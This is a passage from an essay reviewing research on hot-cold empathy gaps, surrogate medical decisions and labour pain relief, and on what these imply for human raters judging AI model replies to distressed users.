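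A participant who has just done an exhausting task might guess that the researchers want sympathy for an exhausted character. Nordgren and his co-authors reduced this risk by presenting the story as part of an unrelated study. In another experiment, they also measured facial expressions, which are harder to fake than ratings. They had 49 students watch a video of a man who mutters that he is starving and then eats four cheeseburgers in three and a half minutes. Half of the students had gone at least four hours without food and sat in a room that smelled of popcorn, while the others had recently eaten. The hungry students reported less contempt for the man (4.23 against 4.96 out of 7). A hidden camera recorded the students' faces, and two coders who didn't know which students were hungry rated the hungry students' expressions as less negative (2.20 against 2.76 on a five-point scale).

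A hot state seems to help people understand only the same state in others. In another experiment, with 149 students, tired participants felt more compassion for the mother, and hungry participants felt more for the man with the cheeseburgers. But hungry participants felt hardly more compassion for the mother than the comparison group did (4.51 against 4.34), and tired participants felt hardly more for the man (2.87 against 2.78). Nordgren concluded that people become more understanding when they feel what the other person feels, and that being worked up is not enough. If so, being hungry would not make a rater better at judging a furious user.

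The table gives the gap between hot and calm participants in each of these experiments. All ratings are out of 7, and the last column shows the gap divided by the standard deviation. The samples include groups not shown in the table.

| Sample | What they rated | In the hot state | Calm | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 students | Fatigue as a cause of the student's result | 5.54 | 4.00 | 1.4 |
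| 102 students | Compassion for the tired mother | 4.35 | 3.66 | 0.6 |
| 49 students | Compassion for the hungry man | 3.30 | 2.73 | 0.5 |
| 149 students | Compassion for the tired mother | 5.13 | 4.34 | 0.6 |
| 149 students | Compassion for the hungry man | 3.56 | 2.78 | 0.7 |

The result for the 49 students could easily be chance (p = 0.10), but the larger experiment found a similar gap. People's explanations of behavior shifted more than their sympathy did. All the participants were students at one university, and the same small team ran every experiment.

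### Rejection and interrogation

Users are more likely to write to an assistant about a break-up than about thirst. Nordgren, Banas and MacDonald (2011) studied social pain, the hurt of being rejected or shamed. According to Kellogg Insight's *Downplaying Social Pain*, they reasoned that because the brain handles social and physical pain through some of the same pathways, people who underestimate one may underestimate the other. The behavioral results matter more than this overlap, which is only a reason to run the experiment. People who had not just been socially excluded judged social pain to be less severe than people who had.

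Outsiders seem to underrate the pain of rejection even though it has a definite cause, which doesn't fit easily with Loewenstein's idea that such feelings are easier to revive. According to the Kellogg School of Management, which announced the results, this gap matters especially for bullying because it affects how outsiders respond and how severely they punish the bullies.

People in different states can also disagree about which category something belongs to. Legal definitions of torture usually depend on how severe the pain is. In *What Constitutes Torture?*, Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011) found that people feeling even a mild version of the pain an interrogation tactic causes were more likely to call the tactic torture, or unethical, than people who felt no pain. Raters apply similar thresholds when their instructions ask whether a message shows severe distress or whether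 a reply is cruel. A calm rater may follow the instructions faithfully and still set the threshold too high.

### Which group is wrong

A difference between tired and rested judges does not show which group is mistaken. Calm people may underestimate the hot state, people in the hot state may overestimate it, or both may be wrong. The interrogation researchers acknowledged all of these possibilities. O'Brien and Ellsworth attribute the error to people in the hot state, describing their cold and thirsty participants as overestimating other people's discomfort.

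One experiment from the 2006 article allows a rough check, because the researchers also measured how pain affected performance. They asked 59 students to memorize 12-digit numbers, about two-thirds of them with one arm in ice water and the rest with an arm in room-temperature water. The students in ice water recalled 5.54 digits on average, and the others recalled 6.40. Ten minutes later, the researchers falsely told everyone in the ice-water group that they had recalled only 30% of the digits, and asked what had caused the poor score. Half of the group put their arm back in the ice water while they answered, and rated the effect of the water at 5.40 out of 7. The other half, who were no longer in pain, rated it at 4.42.

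Nordgren and his co-authors took this as a sign that people underestimate pain once it has gone. But the ice water lowered real scores only from about 53% of the digits to about 46%, so it could explain only a small part of a 30% score. By that standard, even the comfortable half may have blamed the water too much, and the half in pain was further off. Nordgren acknowledges in his thesis that the experiments don't establish whose explanations are accurate, and that people in a hot state may overestimate its influence.

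Putting a rater into the user's state would probably move his answer towards hers, which is useful for learning what she wants in the moment. It would not necessarily help him work out why she did something, because he may attribute too much of her behaviour to that state.

### What memory keeps

Loewenstein argues that the gap arises because people can remember having a feeling but can't bring back its intensity. A woman can remember that she was hungry because she had skipped two meals, and even that she had never been so hungry, but she can't make herself feel the hunger again. So when she judges how hungry a stranger is, she starts from her own present comfort, and her memory does little to correct her estimate.

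A simpler explanation is that calm people don't think about the hot state. Nordgren recalls a hike in Italy for which he and his colleagues packed far too little water. He called this a typical empathy gap, since nobody had been thirsty while packing. A colleague replied that nobody had thought about water at all. A reminder should be enough to close the gap if the colleague was right, but should do little if Loewenstein was.

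Two of the fatigue experiments tested whether instructions could correct these misjudgments. In the 2006 article, 148 students took part in a version of the exam experiment. Some rested participants had to answer as if they were tired, and some tired participants had to keep their own fatigue out of their answers. The instructions made no detectable difference. Tired participants who received them still rated fatigue at 5.08, and rested ones at 4.05. In the experiment with the mother, a third group of rested participants had to imagine being as tired as she was. Their compassion was 3.88, compared with 3.66 for rested participants without the instruction and 4.35 for tired ones, so the instruction closed about a third of the gap. On the other four measures, it closed no more than about an eighth.

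Nordgren concluded that the gap is not simply a matter of what comes to mind. The evidence supports him, but less strongly than he suggests when he says that efforts to help people overcome empathy gaps are likely to fail. The exam experiment had 37 people in each group, so the researchers would probably have missed the effect of an instruction that narrowed the gap by half a point.

The difference between ten and twenty minutes of memorizing is better evidence against the simple explanation that people give fatigue more weight just because they have it in mind. Both groups had fatigue in mind, but the students who memorized for twenty minutes gave it more weight (5.54 versus 4.82). This also suggests that a rater who is a little tired at the end of a normal working day may still underestimate the fatigue of a user who has been up for two nights.

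The ice-water experiment shows how quickly a feeling can lose its force. Ten minutes after the pain, participants still remembered being in the water, but their answers already differed from those of people who were back in it.

The memory explanation may fit emotions less well than bodily drives. Nordgren notes earlier research in which people corrected for the effect of bad weather on their mood once someone had pointed it out. In 2007 he knew of only one published empathy gap outside the bodily drives, for the fear of embarrassment. In that study, far fewer students performed a mime in front of their class for a little money than had agreed to do so a week earlier. Nordgren called the extension to other emotions tentative, though his laboratory had early evidence for anger and disgust. Studies of social pain have since added to the evidence, but there is still much less evidence for anger,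 which matters most for the 1 a.m. message, than for hunger or fatigue.

### People who have been through it

If calm people can't imagine a state, developers could recruit raters who have lived through it, such as divorced people to rate replies to users going through a divorce. Some research supports this idea. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, cite research in which people who had suffered from acne felt more compassion for a teenager with acne, and people who had been abused as children said they would be more likely to step in if they saw a child being abused.

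In their own experiments, they asked people to judge someone who fails to cope. At a March event near Chicago where people plunge into icy water, 54 participants read about Pat, a man who loses his nerve and goes home. Those who answered in the heated waiting room before their own plunge rated their compassion for him at 4.60 out of 7. Those who answered within a week after their plunge rated it at 3.54 and felt more contempt for him. But the people in the waiting room may have been afraid of the cold themselves, so part of the difference could come from sharing Pat's state rather than from lacking experience.

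A second study avoided this problem by including three groups. The researchers recruited 227 Americans online who were currently unemployed, had been unemployed in the past, or had never been unemployed since their first job. All read about a man who gives up his job search after many rejections and begins selling drugs. Compassion for him was highest among the unemployed (5.15), lower among people who had never been unemployed (4.78), and lowest among those who had been unemployed and found work (4.36). The last group also thought unemployment was easier to overcome than the other two groups did.

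Loss of memory can explain why people who have found work judge the man more harshly than people still looking, but not why they judge him more harshly than people who have never been unemployed, who don't have the memory either. Ruttan and colleagues argue that people who have come through a hardship also know that they managed it. Because they no longer feel how hard it was, they wonder why someone else can't manage it too.

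If this is right, experience should make people harsher only towards those who fail. To test this, the researchers gave 323 people, some of whom had been bullied, a story about a bullied high school student. When the student lost control and hurt several classmates, participants who had been bullied felt less compassion for him than those who hadn't (4.89 against 5.43). When he endured the bullying, they felt slightly more (5.98 against 5.68), though that difference could be due to chance. When he lashed out from grief over a dead sibling, having been bullied made no difference to participants' compassion.

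The evidence that people who have been through an experience judge others more harshly than people who haven't is weaker than the article suggests. In the unemployment study and a laboratory study of a tiring test, the researchers compared people who had been through the event with everyone else, including people still going through it. People still going through it were the most sympathetic, so the comparison made the effect look larger. Compared only with people who had no experience, those with past experience were about 0.3 standard deviations harsher in both studies, a difference too small to rule out chance with groups of this size. The plunge and bullying studies made this comparison directly and found differences of about 0.65 and 0.44 standard deviations. A safer conclusion is that people who have been through a situation are less sympathetic to someone who fails in it than people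 who are still going through it.

The laboratory study also replicated the original fatigue effect. The researchers used a version of the same twenty-minute memory task and asked 135 students about an employee who became too tired to finish it. Students who answered straight after the task rated the employee's competence at 54 out of 100, compared with 47 among those who had never done the task. This gap of about 0.4 standard deviations is much smaller than the 1.4 in 2006, though the question was different. Nordgren was an author of both studies, so the result isn't independent confirmation.

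In another study, described by the BPS Research Digest (2016), students watched an actor posing as a fellow participant struggle through a dull task after saying he felt ill and had a doctor's appointment. Students who had lived through more adversity reported more empathy, and this was related to how much of his work they took on. The British Psychological Society also reports on research by Lim and DeSteno, who argue that surviving adversity leads people to believe they can help others effectively, which lets them feel more compassion when the need is great.

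These findings need not conflict with those of Ruttan and colleagues. The ill student was coping, since he was still doing his task, and people with experience respond generously to those who cope. The adversity in these studies was also general hardship, not the particular event the other person was facing. Gerace (2017), in *Does Past Experience Increase Empathy?*, concludes that similar experiences can both help and hinder understanding.

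Recruiting by experience would therefore give different results for different messages. A rater who was once furious with his partner and kept it to himself may warm to a user who is trying to do the same. He may be less patient with a user who asks for help writing the furious message, and less patient than someone who has never been that angry. This is only a prediction, because Ruttan and colleagues measured sympathy, not choices between replies. It also runs against what people expect. When asked which of two teachers would be more lenient towards the violent student, 99 of 112 people chose the one who had been bullied as a teenager. In an article for Quartz's *The science of empathy*, the researchers drew the same lesson for social programs that rely on people who have experienced addiction or poverty.

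Raters may also become less sensitive by doing the job. Ruttan and colleagues cite research by Campbell and others in which people who had heard the same joke several times underestimated how funny it would be to people hearing it for the first time. A rater who has read two hundred messages about break-ups could similarly underestimate how much a break-up affects someone going through one.

### People unlike the judge

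O'Brien and Ellsworth found that cold or thirsty participants did not project their own discomfort onto someone with opposing political views. Thirsty Republicans did not attribute their thirst to liberals, and thirsty liberals did not attribute theirs to Republicans. Politics has no obvious connection with thirst, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Shivering Liberals, Parched Conservatives* points out, so the participants can't have been relying on a stereotype about who drinks more water. O'Brien and Ellsworth suspect that judging people unlike ourselves is more automatic than applying a stereotype.

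This limits the idea that people always begin with themselves. The women who read about Tom's testicular cancer still consulted their own imagined reactions, even though they could never have the disease, so an obvious difference doesn't always stop people from doing this. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Empathy Doesn’t Extend Across the Political Aisle*, O'Brien suggests that people can look past a different gender or nationality but see a political opponent as extremely different. The two experiments tested only politics, so the comparison with gender and nationality is his interpretation. Ahn and colleagues found that a general sense of similarity to the other person also affects how much people project their thirst, which suggests that the result isn't limited to American politics.

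Choosing raters who share their users' backgrounds and views may not help them judge how an upset user feels. People are more likely to treat their own state as a guide to someone else's when that person is similar to them, and a rater is usually calm. If he thinks the user is just like him, he may be more confident that she will think sensibly by morning, because he would. If he dislikes her views, he may not consult his own feelings at all, so even if he happened to be angry, he would understand her anger no better.

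A rater who shares a user's religion or hometown may still understand what a quarrel with her mother-in-law involves and how hard it would be for her to move out. These experiments gave everyone the same short story and varied only the judge's state or the character's politics, so they don't show how much such knowledge helps.

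## Patients and the people who decide for them

Raters almost never find out whether they guessed a user's wishes correctly. Such guesses are better documented in medicine. When a patient is unconscious or too confused to choose a treatment, doctors usually turn to a relative, and researchers have spent decades checking how well relatives know what patients want. Patients also change their minds when they fall ill or go into labour, so doctors have had to ask which wishes they should follow.

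### How well relatives predict a patient's choice

Doctors ask a surrogate, someone who decides on a patient's behalf, to use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen if able. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) pooled 16 studies of how well surrogates do this, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 imagined situations, such as a coma after a major stroke. Patients said whether they would want a treatment such as a ventilator, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Surrogates whom patients had picked did no better than next of kin whom the law assigned, and talking about the patient's wishes beforehand made no reliable difference.

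Other estimates are similar. Across the studies in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), median agreement was 71%, and the middle half of the results fell between 64% and 75%. In one of those studies, from 1997, surrogates predicted better if they had listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher.

Hot states play little part in these figures. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2007) explains that researchers cannot find out what patients want while they are incapacitated, so they ask them in advance about imagined situations. For example, a woman who can still speak for herself says what she would want in a coma, and her husband predicts her answer. Neither of them is in the state they are discussing, yet such predictions are wrong about a third of the time. So if raters disagreed with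 a third of upset users, that alone would not show a hot-cold empathy gap. Researchers would also need raters to judge replies to calm users, because only the extra error on upset users could come from the gap.

Percentages of agreement can also flatter the person who is guessing. In a 2013 study of stroke, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 pairs whether the patient would want tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots. Surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and surrogates predicted "yes" for 195 of them. Random guesses in those proportions would match the patients' answers 95.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, from 0 for no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement:

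κ = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

Five patients did not want the drug, and the surrogates identified one of them. Patients were more divided about joining a certain kind of clinical trial, and on that question agreement between patients and surrogates fell to about 49% and kappa to −0.02.

Agreement between raters and users needs the same check. If nine in ten users prefer the calmer of two replies, a rater who always picks the calmer one will agree with users 90% of the time. But he will be wrong about every user who preferred the other reply, and those may be the users in the hottest states.

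*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over thought their partners wanted at the end of life with what the partners reported. Nearly 95% of the people surveyed would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they had lost the capacity to decide and doctors thought they were unlikely to regain it. Only 81% of respondents answered correctly for their partner, while 8% answered incorrectly and the rest said they had no idea. Assuming that everyone would forgo treatment would have been right more often. Respondents were often mistaken on questions where opinions were more divided. On resuscitation, 27% were wrong about what their partner would want, and 42% were wrong about whether choosing where to die mattered to their partner.

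More than 80% of the respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who said "very well" got only about two-thirds of a question more right, out of 11, than the least confident. A rater's confidence that he understands a user may be an equally weak sign that he does.

Surrogates who don't know what a patient wants tend to choose what they would want themselves, as people did in a 2024 experiment described in *The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness* (Maksimovic, Grassi and colleagues, 2026). Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020), in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, found that surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set their own aside. They add that some errors may come from different attitudes to risk. For example,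 a husband can know exactly what his wife values and still be more willing than she is to take risks for a chance of recovery.

Some surrogates don't try to predict the patient's choice. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) cites a survey, mainly of white, educated American women, in which 78% of surrogates paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022) reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates about software that would predict what a patient wants. Five said they wouldn't use it, because they decided according to the patient's best interests. These surrogates resemble the rater who knows that the user wants the furious message but chooses the other reply because he thinks the message would harm her. Researchers who scored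 these surrogates on prediction would count a moral choice as an error.

Reviews since the early 1990s have generally found that relatives and clinicians also misjudge a chronically ill patient's quality of life, rating it somewhat lower than the patient does. Their ratings are closer to the patient's on things they can see, such as whether the patient can walk, than on mood. People imagining an illness may think mostly of what it takes away, while the patient has had time to get used to it. This error runs in the opposite direction from the cold-to-hot gap, so a rater may exaggerate how bad a user's life is in general while underestimating how bad she feels in the moment.

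### Chemotherapy before and after

Slevin, Stubbs and colleagues (1990), in *Attitudes to chemotherapy*, asked people to imagine a harsh course of chemotherapy and say how large a chance of benefit would make it worth having. The respondents were patients with cancer, a matched group without it, cancer specialists, general practitioners and cancer nurses. The table gives the median answer for the smallest acceptable chance of a cure.

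| Group | Smallest chance of cure they would accept |
|---|---|
| Patients with cancer | 1% |
| Oncologists | 10% |
| General practitioners | 25% |
| Cancer nurses | 50% |
| Radiotherapists | 50% |
| People without cancer | 50% |

About 42% of patients would accept the harsh chemotherapy if it added only three months of life, compared with 10% of people without cancer, 6% of oncologists and no radiotherapists.

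Ignorance of the side effects can't fully explain the difference, because nurses see those side effects every day and answered like the public. Unlike everyone else, the patients had cancer, which changed both their feelings and their circumstances, and we can't separate their effects by comparing the groups. A healthy nurse may underestimate how much she would want to live if she were ill, which would be a cold-to-hot gap. She may also be answering sensibly for someone who isn't dying.

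The patients were only partly in a hot state, because many were just beginning treatment and knew what it was like to fear death from cancer but not to be sick from chemotherapy. Silvestri, Pritchard and Welch (1998), in *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, interviewed 81 American patients who had already had chemotherapy. The researchers described a woman whom doctors expected to live for four months without treatment, and asked each patient whether, in her place, they would accept chemotherapy to live one week longer. If the patient said no, the researchers raised the extra time to a month, then three months, and so on up to two years.

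The median patient wanted 4.5 extra months of life to accept chemotherapy with mild side effects and 9 months to accept severe ones. The researchers then asked patients to choose between comfort care and chemotherapy that would add about three months, with a one in five chance of severe side effects. Only 22% chose chemotherapy, although all the patients had already had it. But 68% would have accepted it if it substantially relieved their symptoms without prolonging life.

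The 42% and the 22% come from different cancers, countries and questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure how going through chemotherapy changes people's wishes. Silvestri and colleagues thought some patients might not have received the treatment they would have chosen if fully informed, since only a quarter remembered anyone discussing comfort care as an option. They also thought experience may have changed the patients' minds. Consistent with that, patients who remembered a worse quality of life during treatment wanted a longer survival benefit before they would accept chemotherapy.

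The researchers waited at least a month after chemotherapy ended before interviewing anyone, so that recent side effects would not influence the answers. This is a reasonable precaution unless the sick patient's answer is the one that counts, rather than the calm patient's, in which case the delay removed the evidence the researchers needed.

Individual patients also differed far more than the medians suggest. Five would have accepted severe side effects for one more week of life, and nine would have refused them even for two years. One of the five hoped that someone would discover a cure during that week. A woman who refused said she had lived a full life and didn't want anything to spoil the time she had left. A doctor who knew what the typical patient wanted, and assumed these two wanted the same, would have been wrong about both.

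### Pain relief before, during and after labour

Loewenstein's example of women who changed their minds about anaesthesia covers only part of the original study. In *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values* (1984), Christensen-Szalanski asked women about their preferences about a month before the birth, in early labour, in active labour, and about a month afterwards. Before the birth and in early labour, they preferred to avoid anaesthesia. In active labour, they cared more about avoiding pain. A month after the birth, their preferences had shifted back towards avoiding anaesthesia.

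Christensen-Szalanski explained the reversal through discounting, in which relief from pain counts for little when the pain is a month away and for a great deal once it arrives. On this account, a woman can predict the pain perfectly and still change her mind, as the office workers did about eating fruit. Loewenstein attributed the reversal to a failure to appreciate the pain in advance. Both explanations fit the women's choices, but they have different implications for whether a birth plan should be binding.

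Later evidence on how well plans predict choices is mixed. *Exploring Women's Preferences for Labor Epidural Analgesia* (2003) recruited women from antenatal classes and found that wanting an epidural (an injection near the spine that numbs the lower body) did not predict having one, though earlier research had found that it did. Women who had given birth more often were keener on epidurals, as were women with more education and income. If the link with previous births reflects experience, some women do learn from one labour for the next, even if they can't recall how the pain felt.

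A woman in labour may also have to convince someone who isn't in pain that she needs relief. *Women's expectations about birth, requests for pain relief in labor* (2023) reports interviews with women who had planned to avoid drugs but asked for them when labour was longer or more painful than they had expected. One woman, given the name Indigo, asked twice and recalled staff telling her that "you are coping really well, and you don't need one". She thought they had misread her because she "wasn't a screamer" and went quiet when in pain. Staff put off several requests for an epidural from another woman, Louise, who finally told her partner to make them act. These are the women's own accounts, and staff may have had medical reasons for waiting. But Indigo's explanation also applies to raters, who have only a user's words to go on and may think a very distressed user is coping because she writes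 in full sentences.

### Which wish should count

Most medical practice gives priority to what people want when they are calm. Substituted judgment and advance directives, the documents in which people record their wishes for a time when they can't speak, both rest on the assumption that a person can decide beforehand for a state she isn't in. This is reasonable because a calm person can weigh a wish against her other plans and the people it affects, and she will usually live with the results for longer than the hot state lasts. People in hot states sometimes favour their calm preferences too. A person who says she feels "out of control" is already disowning what she is doing. The evidence from women in labour also seems to support giving priority to calm preferences, since the women wanted the same thing before the birth and a month after it.

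But the two calm answers don't independently support each other. If calm people underestimate pain, the same woman will underestimate it in both interviews. When she is calm, she also doesn't have to bear the pain she is making a rule about.

It matters what a woman foresaw when she made her birth plan. Suppose one woman says, "I will beg for an epidural, and I want you to talk me through another half hour before you call anyone." She has predicted her own request and given an instruction about it. Another woman says that she doesn't expect to need an epidural. If she later asks for one, her plan rested on a wrong forecast, and it gives the midwife little reason to refuse. If calm people fail to predict between 30% and 45% of the change that a hot state brings, as the hunger experiments suggest, many plans will rest on similar mistakes. A plan looks more like the first woman's if discounting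 explains the childbirth results, and more like the second's if projection bias does.

The argument for deferring to a patient in pain is that only she fully knows how bad it is. Everyone else, including her own calm self, is estimating. Slevin and colleagues suggested that perhaps only people who face such life-and-death decisions can evaluate them. Some economists have also argued that it can be rational for a patient near death to spend heavily on treatment, because hope makes her remaining time worth more to her. If they are right, a patient who accepts treatment for a 1% chance of cure has more reason to want it than she did when she was well.

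However, feeling a pain tells a person only about the pain, not about everything else the decision affects. Because of the hot-to-cold gap, she may know less than usual about what she will want next month. If knowing a feeling best were enough to settle the decision, a man recovering from heroin addiction would have the final word on whether he should have heroin, and few people would accept that, including the man himself the next day. The woman in labour has a stronger claim than he does, even if her pain is no more intense than his craving, because the relief she wants usually does her little harm afterwards, while heroin may do him a great deal. So people who seem to disagree about which self should decide may in fact disagree about the consequences of doing what that self wants.

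Researchers can ask the same person at several times instead of deciding in advance which answer should count. Slevin and colleagues gave half of their patients the questionnaire again three months into treatment, and Silvestri and colleagues admitted that their results might have differed if they had interviewed patients at the time of their first decision. Repeated questions show whether a person's wishes conflict, and they don't if the person refuses resuscitation when well, when ill and after recovering.

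When a woman's answers conflict, asking her more times won't settle which one to follow. Christensen-Szalanski asked on four occasions, and on three of them women leaned against anaesthesia. Counting each occasion equally favours the preference women had when calm, but only because he asked more often when the pain was mild or absent. Six interviews during active labour would have reversed the result. Weighting each answer by how strongly the woman felt would also favour her preference during active labour. Any rule for combining the answers therefore depends on a judgement about which of her wishes matter more. The last interview has another problem, because by then a woman knows how the birth went, and a healthy baby may make the pain seem unimportant.

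Asking at several times is still the most useful of these approaches, provided that researchers don't just average the answers. A person in a hot state knows best how bad it is and what would relieve it, but once calm, she can usually better judge how much that relief matters to the rest of her life. A doctor who keeps these questions apart can take a request for pain relief seriously as evidence about the pain and still ask whether the patient foresaw that pain when she made her plan.

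### What carries over to an upset user

A rater is in a worse position than most surrogates. Surrogates have often known the patient for decades, while a rater has only a few paragraphs from a stranger. He should expect to misjudge many users even when he and the user are both calm, and to substitute his own preferences when a message doesn't reveal the user's. He is also likely to start judging what is good for the user instead of what she wants, unless his instructions specify which to judge.

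Surrogates decide for patients who can't decide for themselves, and Shalowitz and colleagues had no way to get an incapacitated patient's own answer. The user of an assistant can usually speak for herself, so developers don't have to rely on a rater's guess about her. They can ask her which reply she prefers while she is upset and ask her again the next day.

The stakes also differ. A patient who dies after refusing resuscitation can't reconsider, and a patient can't undo a course of chemotherapy. A conversation with an assistant can continue in the morning, so the assistant can suggest waiting and still write the furious message then if the user wants it, although she can't take it back once she sends it.

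The invented numbers from the 1 a.m. example show how much this matters. Sending the message is worth 3 points more than waiting while she is angry. Suppose that in the morning she will either be glad to have sent it or regret it, by 5 points either way, and let p be the chance that she will be glad. If tonight were her only chance to send it, the expected gain from sending would be

3 + 5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 2

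so she should send it if p is above 0.2. If she can also send it in the morning, she doesn't lose the 5 points by waiting, and the gain from sending tonight is

3 − 5(1 − p) = 5p − 2

Now p has to be above 0.4. Because she can resume the conversation, she should be twice as sure before she sends the message, and no one has to decide that her calm self has more authority. Being able to resume also gives the rater a reason to prefer reply B without guessing what she wants.

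The calculation assumes that she comes back and that she loses only 3 points by waiting, but neither is certain. A user who feels brushed off by the assistant may close the window and send something worse that she wrote herself. If she is frightened or in despair, a conversation tomorrow can't help her through tonight. Indigo gave birth soon after her second request, and by then an epidural would have been no use to her. Unlike an epidural, the furious message also goes to someone else. Her partner has an interest in whether she sends it, and she can't speak for him, whether she is angry or calm.

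## Emotional support rated by the person who asked and by people who only read it

Several research teams have asked people who sought emotional support to rate the replies they received, and have compared their ratings with those of people who only read the exchange. The two often differ even when nobody involved is in a very hot state, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from emotion.

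In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) pointed out that researchers usually tested a language model by having outsiders judge its finished text. They recorded 1,015 sessions in which people used four models for tasks such as chatting, solving crosswords and writing metaphors, and asked the users about the experience. Even the model that did worst in the usual tests could do as well as the others, or better, for the people using it. Crosswords rarely put anyone in a hot state, so users and onlookers can disagree for reasons other than a hot-cold empathy gap.

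### Support seekers, crowd workers and experts

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing raters with troubled users. It reuses data from a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, in which 501 people recruited online recorded an account of a complex personal situation and received a written reply from another participant or from Bing Chat, Microsoft's AI assistant. These support seekers then rated how heard the reply made them feel. Six of their ratings match questions that readers also answered: how far the reply made the seeker feel understood, validated (told that their feelings are understandable), affirmed, accepted, seen and cared for.

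Kumar and colleagues drew 50 of these exchanges, all with human-written replies, and compared the seekers' ratings with those of two groups of readers. Two to four crowd workers, people paid to do small tasks online, had rated each exchange. Three communication experts, who were also co-authors of the article, rated all 50. Readers had to predict effects on the other person, such as how far a reply would make them feel understood. A reader who found a reply comforting but unwise was therefore supposed to give it a high score. This removes one source of confusion from the 1 a.m. example, where a rater may mark reply B only because he thinks reply A would do harm.

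The table gives the agreement on those six questions, measured by weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for rating scales.

| Who is compared | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Seekers and crowd workers | 0.33 (median) |
| Seekers and experts | 0.11 (median) |
| Crowd workers and experts | 0.14 to 0.20 |
| Pairs of experts | 0.39 to 0.69 |

The experts agreed with one another much more than they agreed with the seekers whose feelings they were predicting. Random error by the experts can't explain this, because it would have made them disagree with one another too. Either the experts shared a standard that the seekers didn't, or the seekers' ratings were unreliable.

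Kumar and colleagues' comments on other conversations suggest what the experts' standard might be. In a set of practice conversations about trouble at work, one supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts marked this as dismissive because it treats one person's problem as everybody's. Of four crowd workers, one thought it validated the partner's feelings, another that it showed understanding, and a third that it encouraged the partner to say more. Only the fourth agreed with the experts. In nearly half of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. The researchers suspect that crowd workers give credit for good intentions. Someone who is hurting may do the same, but we can't learn that from these conversations because the partner with the trouble wasn't human.

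With only 50 exchanges, each kappa could easily be off by 0.1 or more. The experts' answers to the six questions also overlapped so heavily that the questions come close to measuring the same thing. None of them covers whether the reply agreed with the seeker about who was to blame, which is separate from whether it was comforting.

### What a weighted kappa of 0.33 means

The kappa used in the stroke study treats every disagreement alike. That makes sense for a yes-or-no question, but on a seven-point scale a 5 and a 6 are closer than a 1 and a 7. Kumar and colleagues therefore used a version that squares the distance between two ratings:

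κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the paired ratings) / (average squared difference if the ratings were paired at random)

Kumar and colleagues consider the common labels for these values arbitrary ("fair" for 0.2 to 0.4, "moderate" for 0.4 to 0.6). As a practical benchmark, they used the experts' agreement with one another, which had a median of 0.58 across all their questions. The crowd workers' 0.33 is a little over half of that.

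Kappa also falls when one group simply gives higher scores than the other. Suppose that seekers' and readers' scores are equally spread out, with a standard deviation of 1, that their average scores differ by d points, and that the correlation between them is r. The formula then reduces to

κ = 2r / (2 + d²)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that r is 0.5 for both crowd workers and experts, so both groups are equally good at telling which replies comforted people more. If crowd workers' scores are one point lower than the seekers' on average, kappa is 1 / 3, or 0.33. If experts' scores are 2.5 points lower, kappa is 1 / 8.25, or 0.12. Kumar and colleagues found almost exactly these values, and in this example the difference between them comes entirely from how strictly each group scores.

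Differences in strictness probably account for part of the result. The seekers mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7, and the experts scored lower than crowd workers on 18 of the study's 21 questions. Without the averages, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from strictness and how much from raters failing to see which replies helped.

Uniformly strict scoring doesn't affect preference labels, because a rater who scores every reply 2.5 points too low will still choose the same reply from a pair. It would matter if a developer required a reply to score at least 5 before counting it as supportive. But the results don't show whether readers would prefer the same replies as seekers, because each seeker rated only one reply.

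Kumar and colleagues suggest that the seekers' high scores reflect politeness or a wish to give the expected answer, and that crowd workers share this habit, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. Alternatively, modest replies may have comforted the seekers, and calm experts may have underestimated how much a few kind sentences mean to someone in trouble, which would be a cold-to-hot gap. Under either explanation, seekers would score replies higher than experts do, so the study can't separate the two. If each seeker had rated two replies, politeness would have raised both scores, and the difference between them would have been more informative.

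When most ratings sit at the top of a scale, measured agreement also depends more on the choice of statistic. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges' scores with people's ratings of their own support conversations. Agreement was about 0.40 with one rank correlation formula and 0.15 with a statistic that allows for tied scores. Some drop was to be expected because the two statistics use different scales, and the source is a company preprint that argues against using human ratings as a standard. But its explanation, that too many people gave the top marks on a five-point scale, fits the pattern among the support seekers.

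### Chatbot conversations from the inside and the outside

*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) uses far more conversations, though its four chatbots all predate ChatGPT. The conversations come from an earlier experiment in which participants received an emotion and a description of a situation, played someone in that situation, and talked with every chatbot. Half the situations were positive and half negative, and the experiment produced 1,920 dialogues. After each one, the participant rated the chatbot's politeness, empathy and likability, among other things, and gave the dialogue an overall score on a three-point scale. In 2023 the researchers had three crowd workers read each dialogue and answer the same questions.

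The participants' rankings differed between the chatbots and depended on whether the emotion they were acting out was positive or negative. The readers' rankings showed no detectable effect of the emotion (p = 0.35), and only one chatbot stood out from the rest in them. People playing someone grieving apparently judged the chatbots differently from people playing someone delighted, and the readers did not pick up on that difference.

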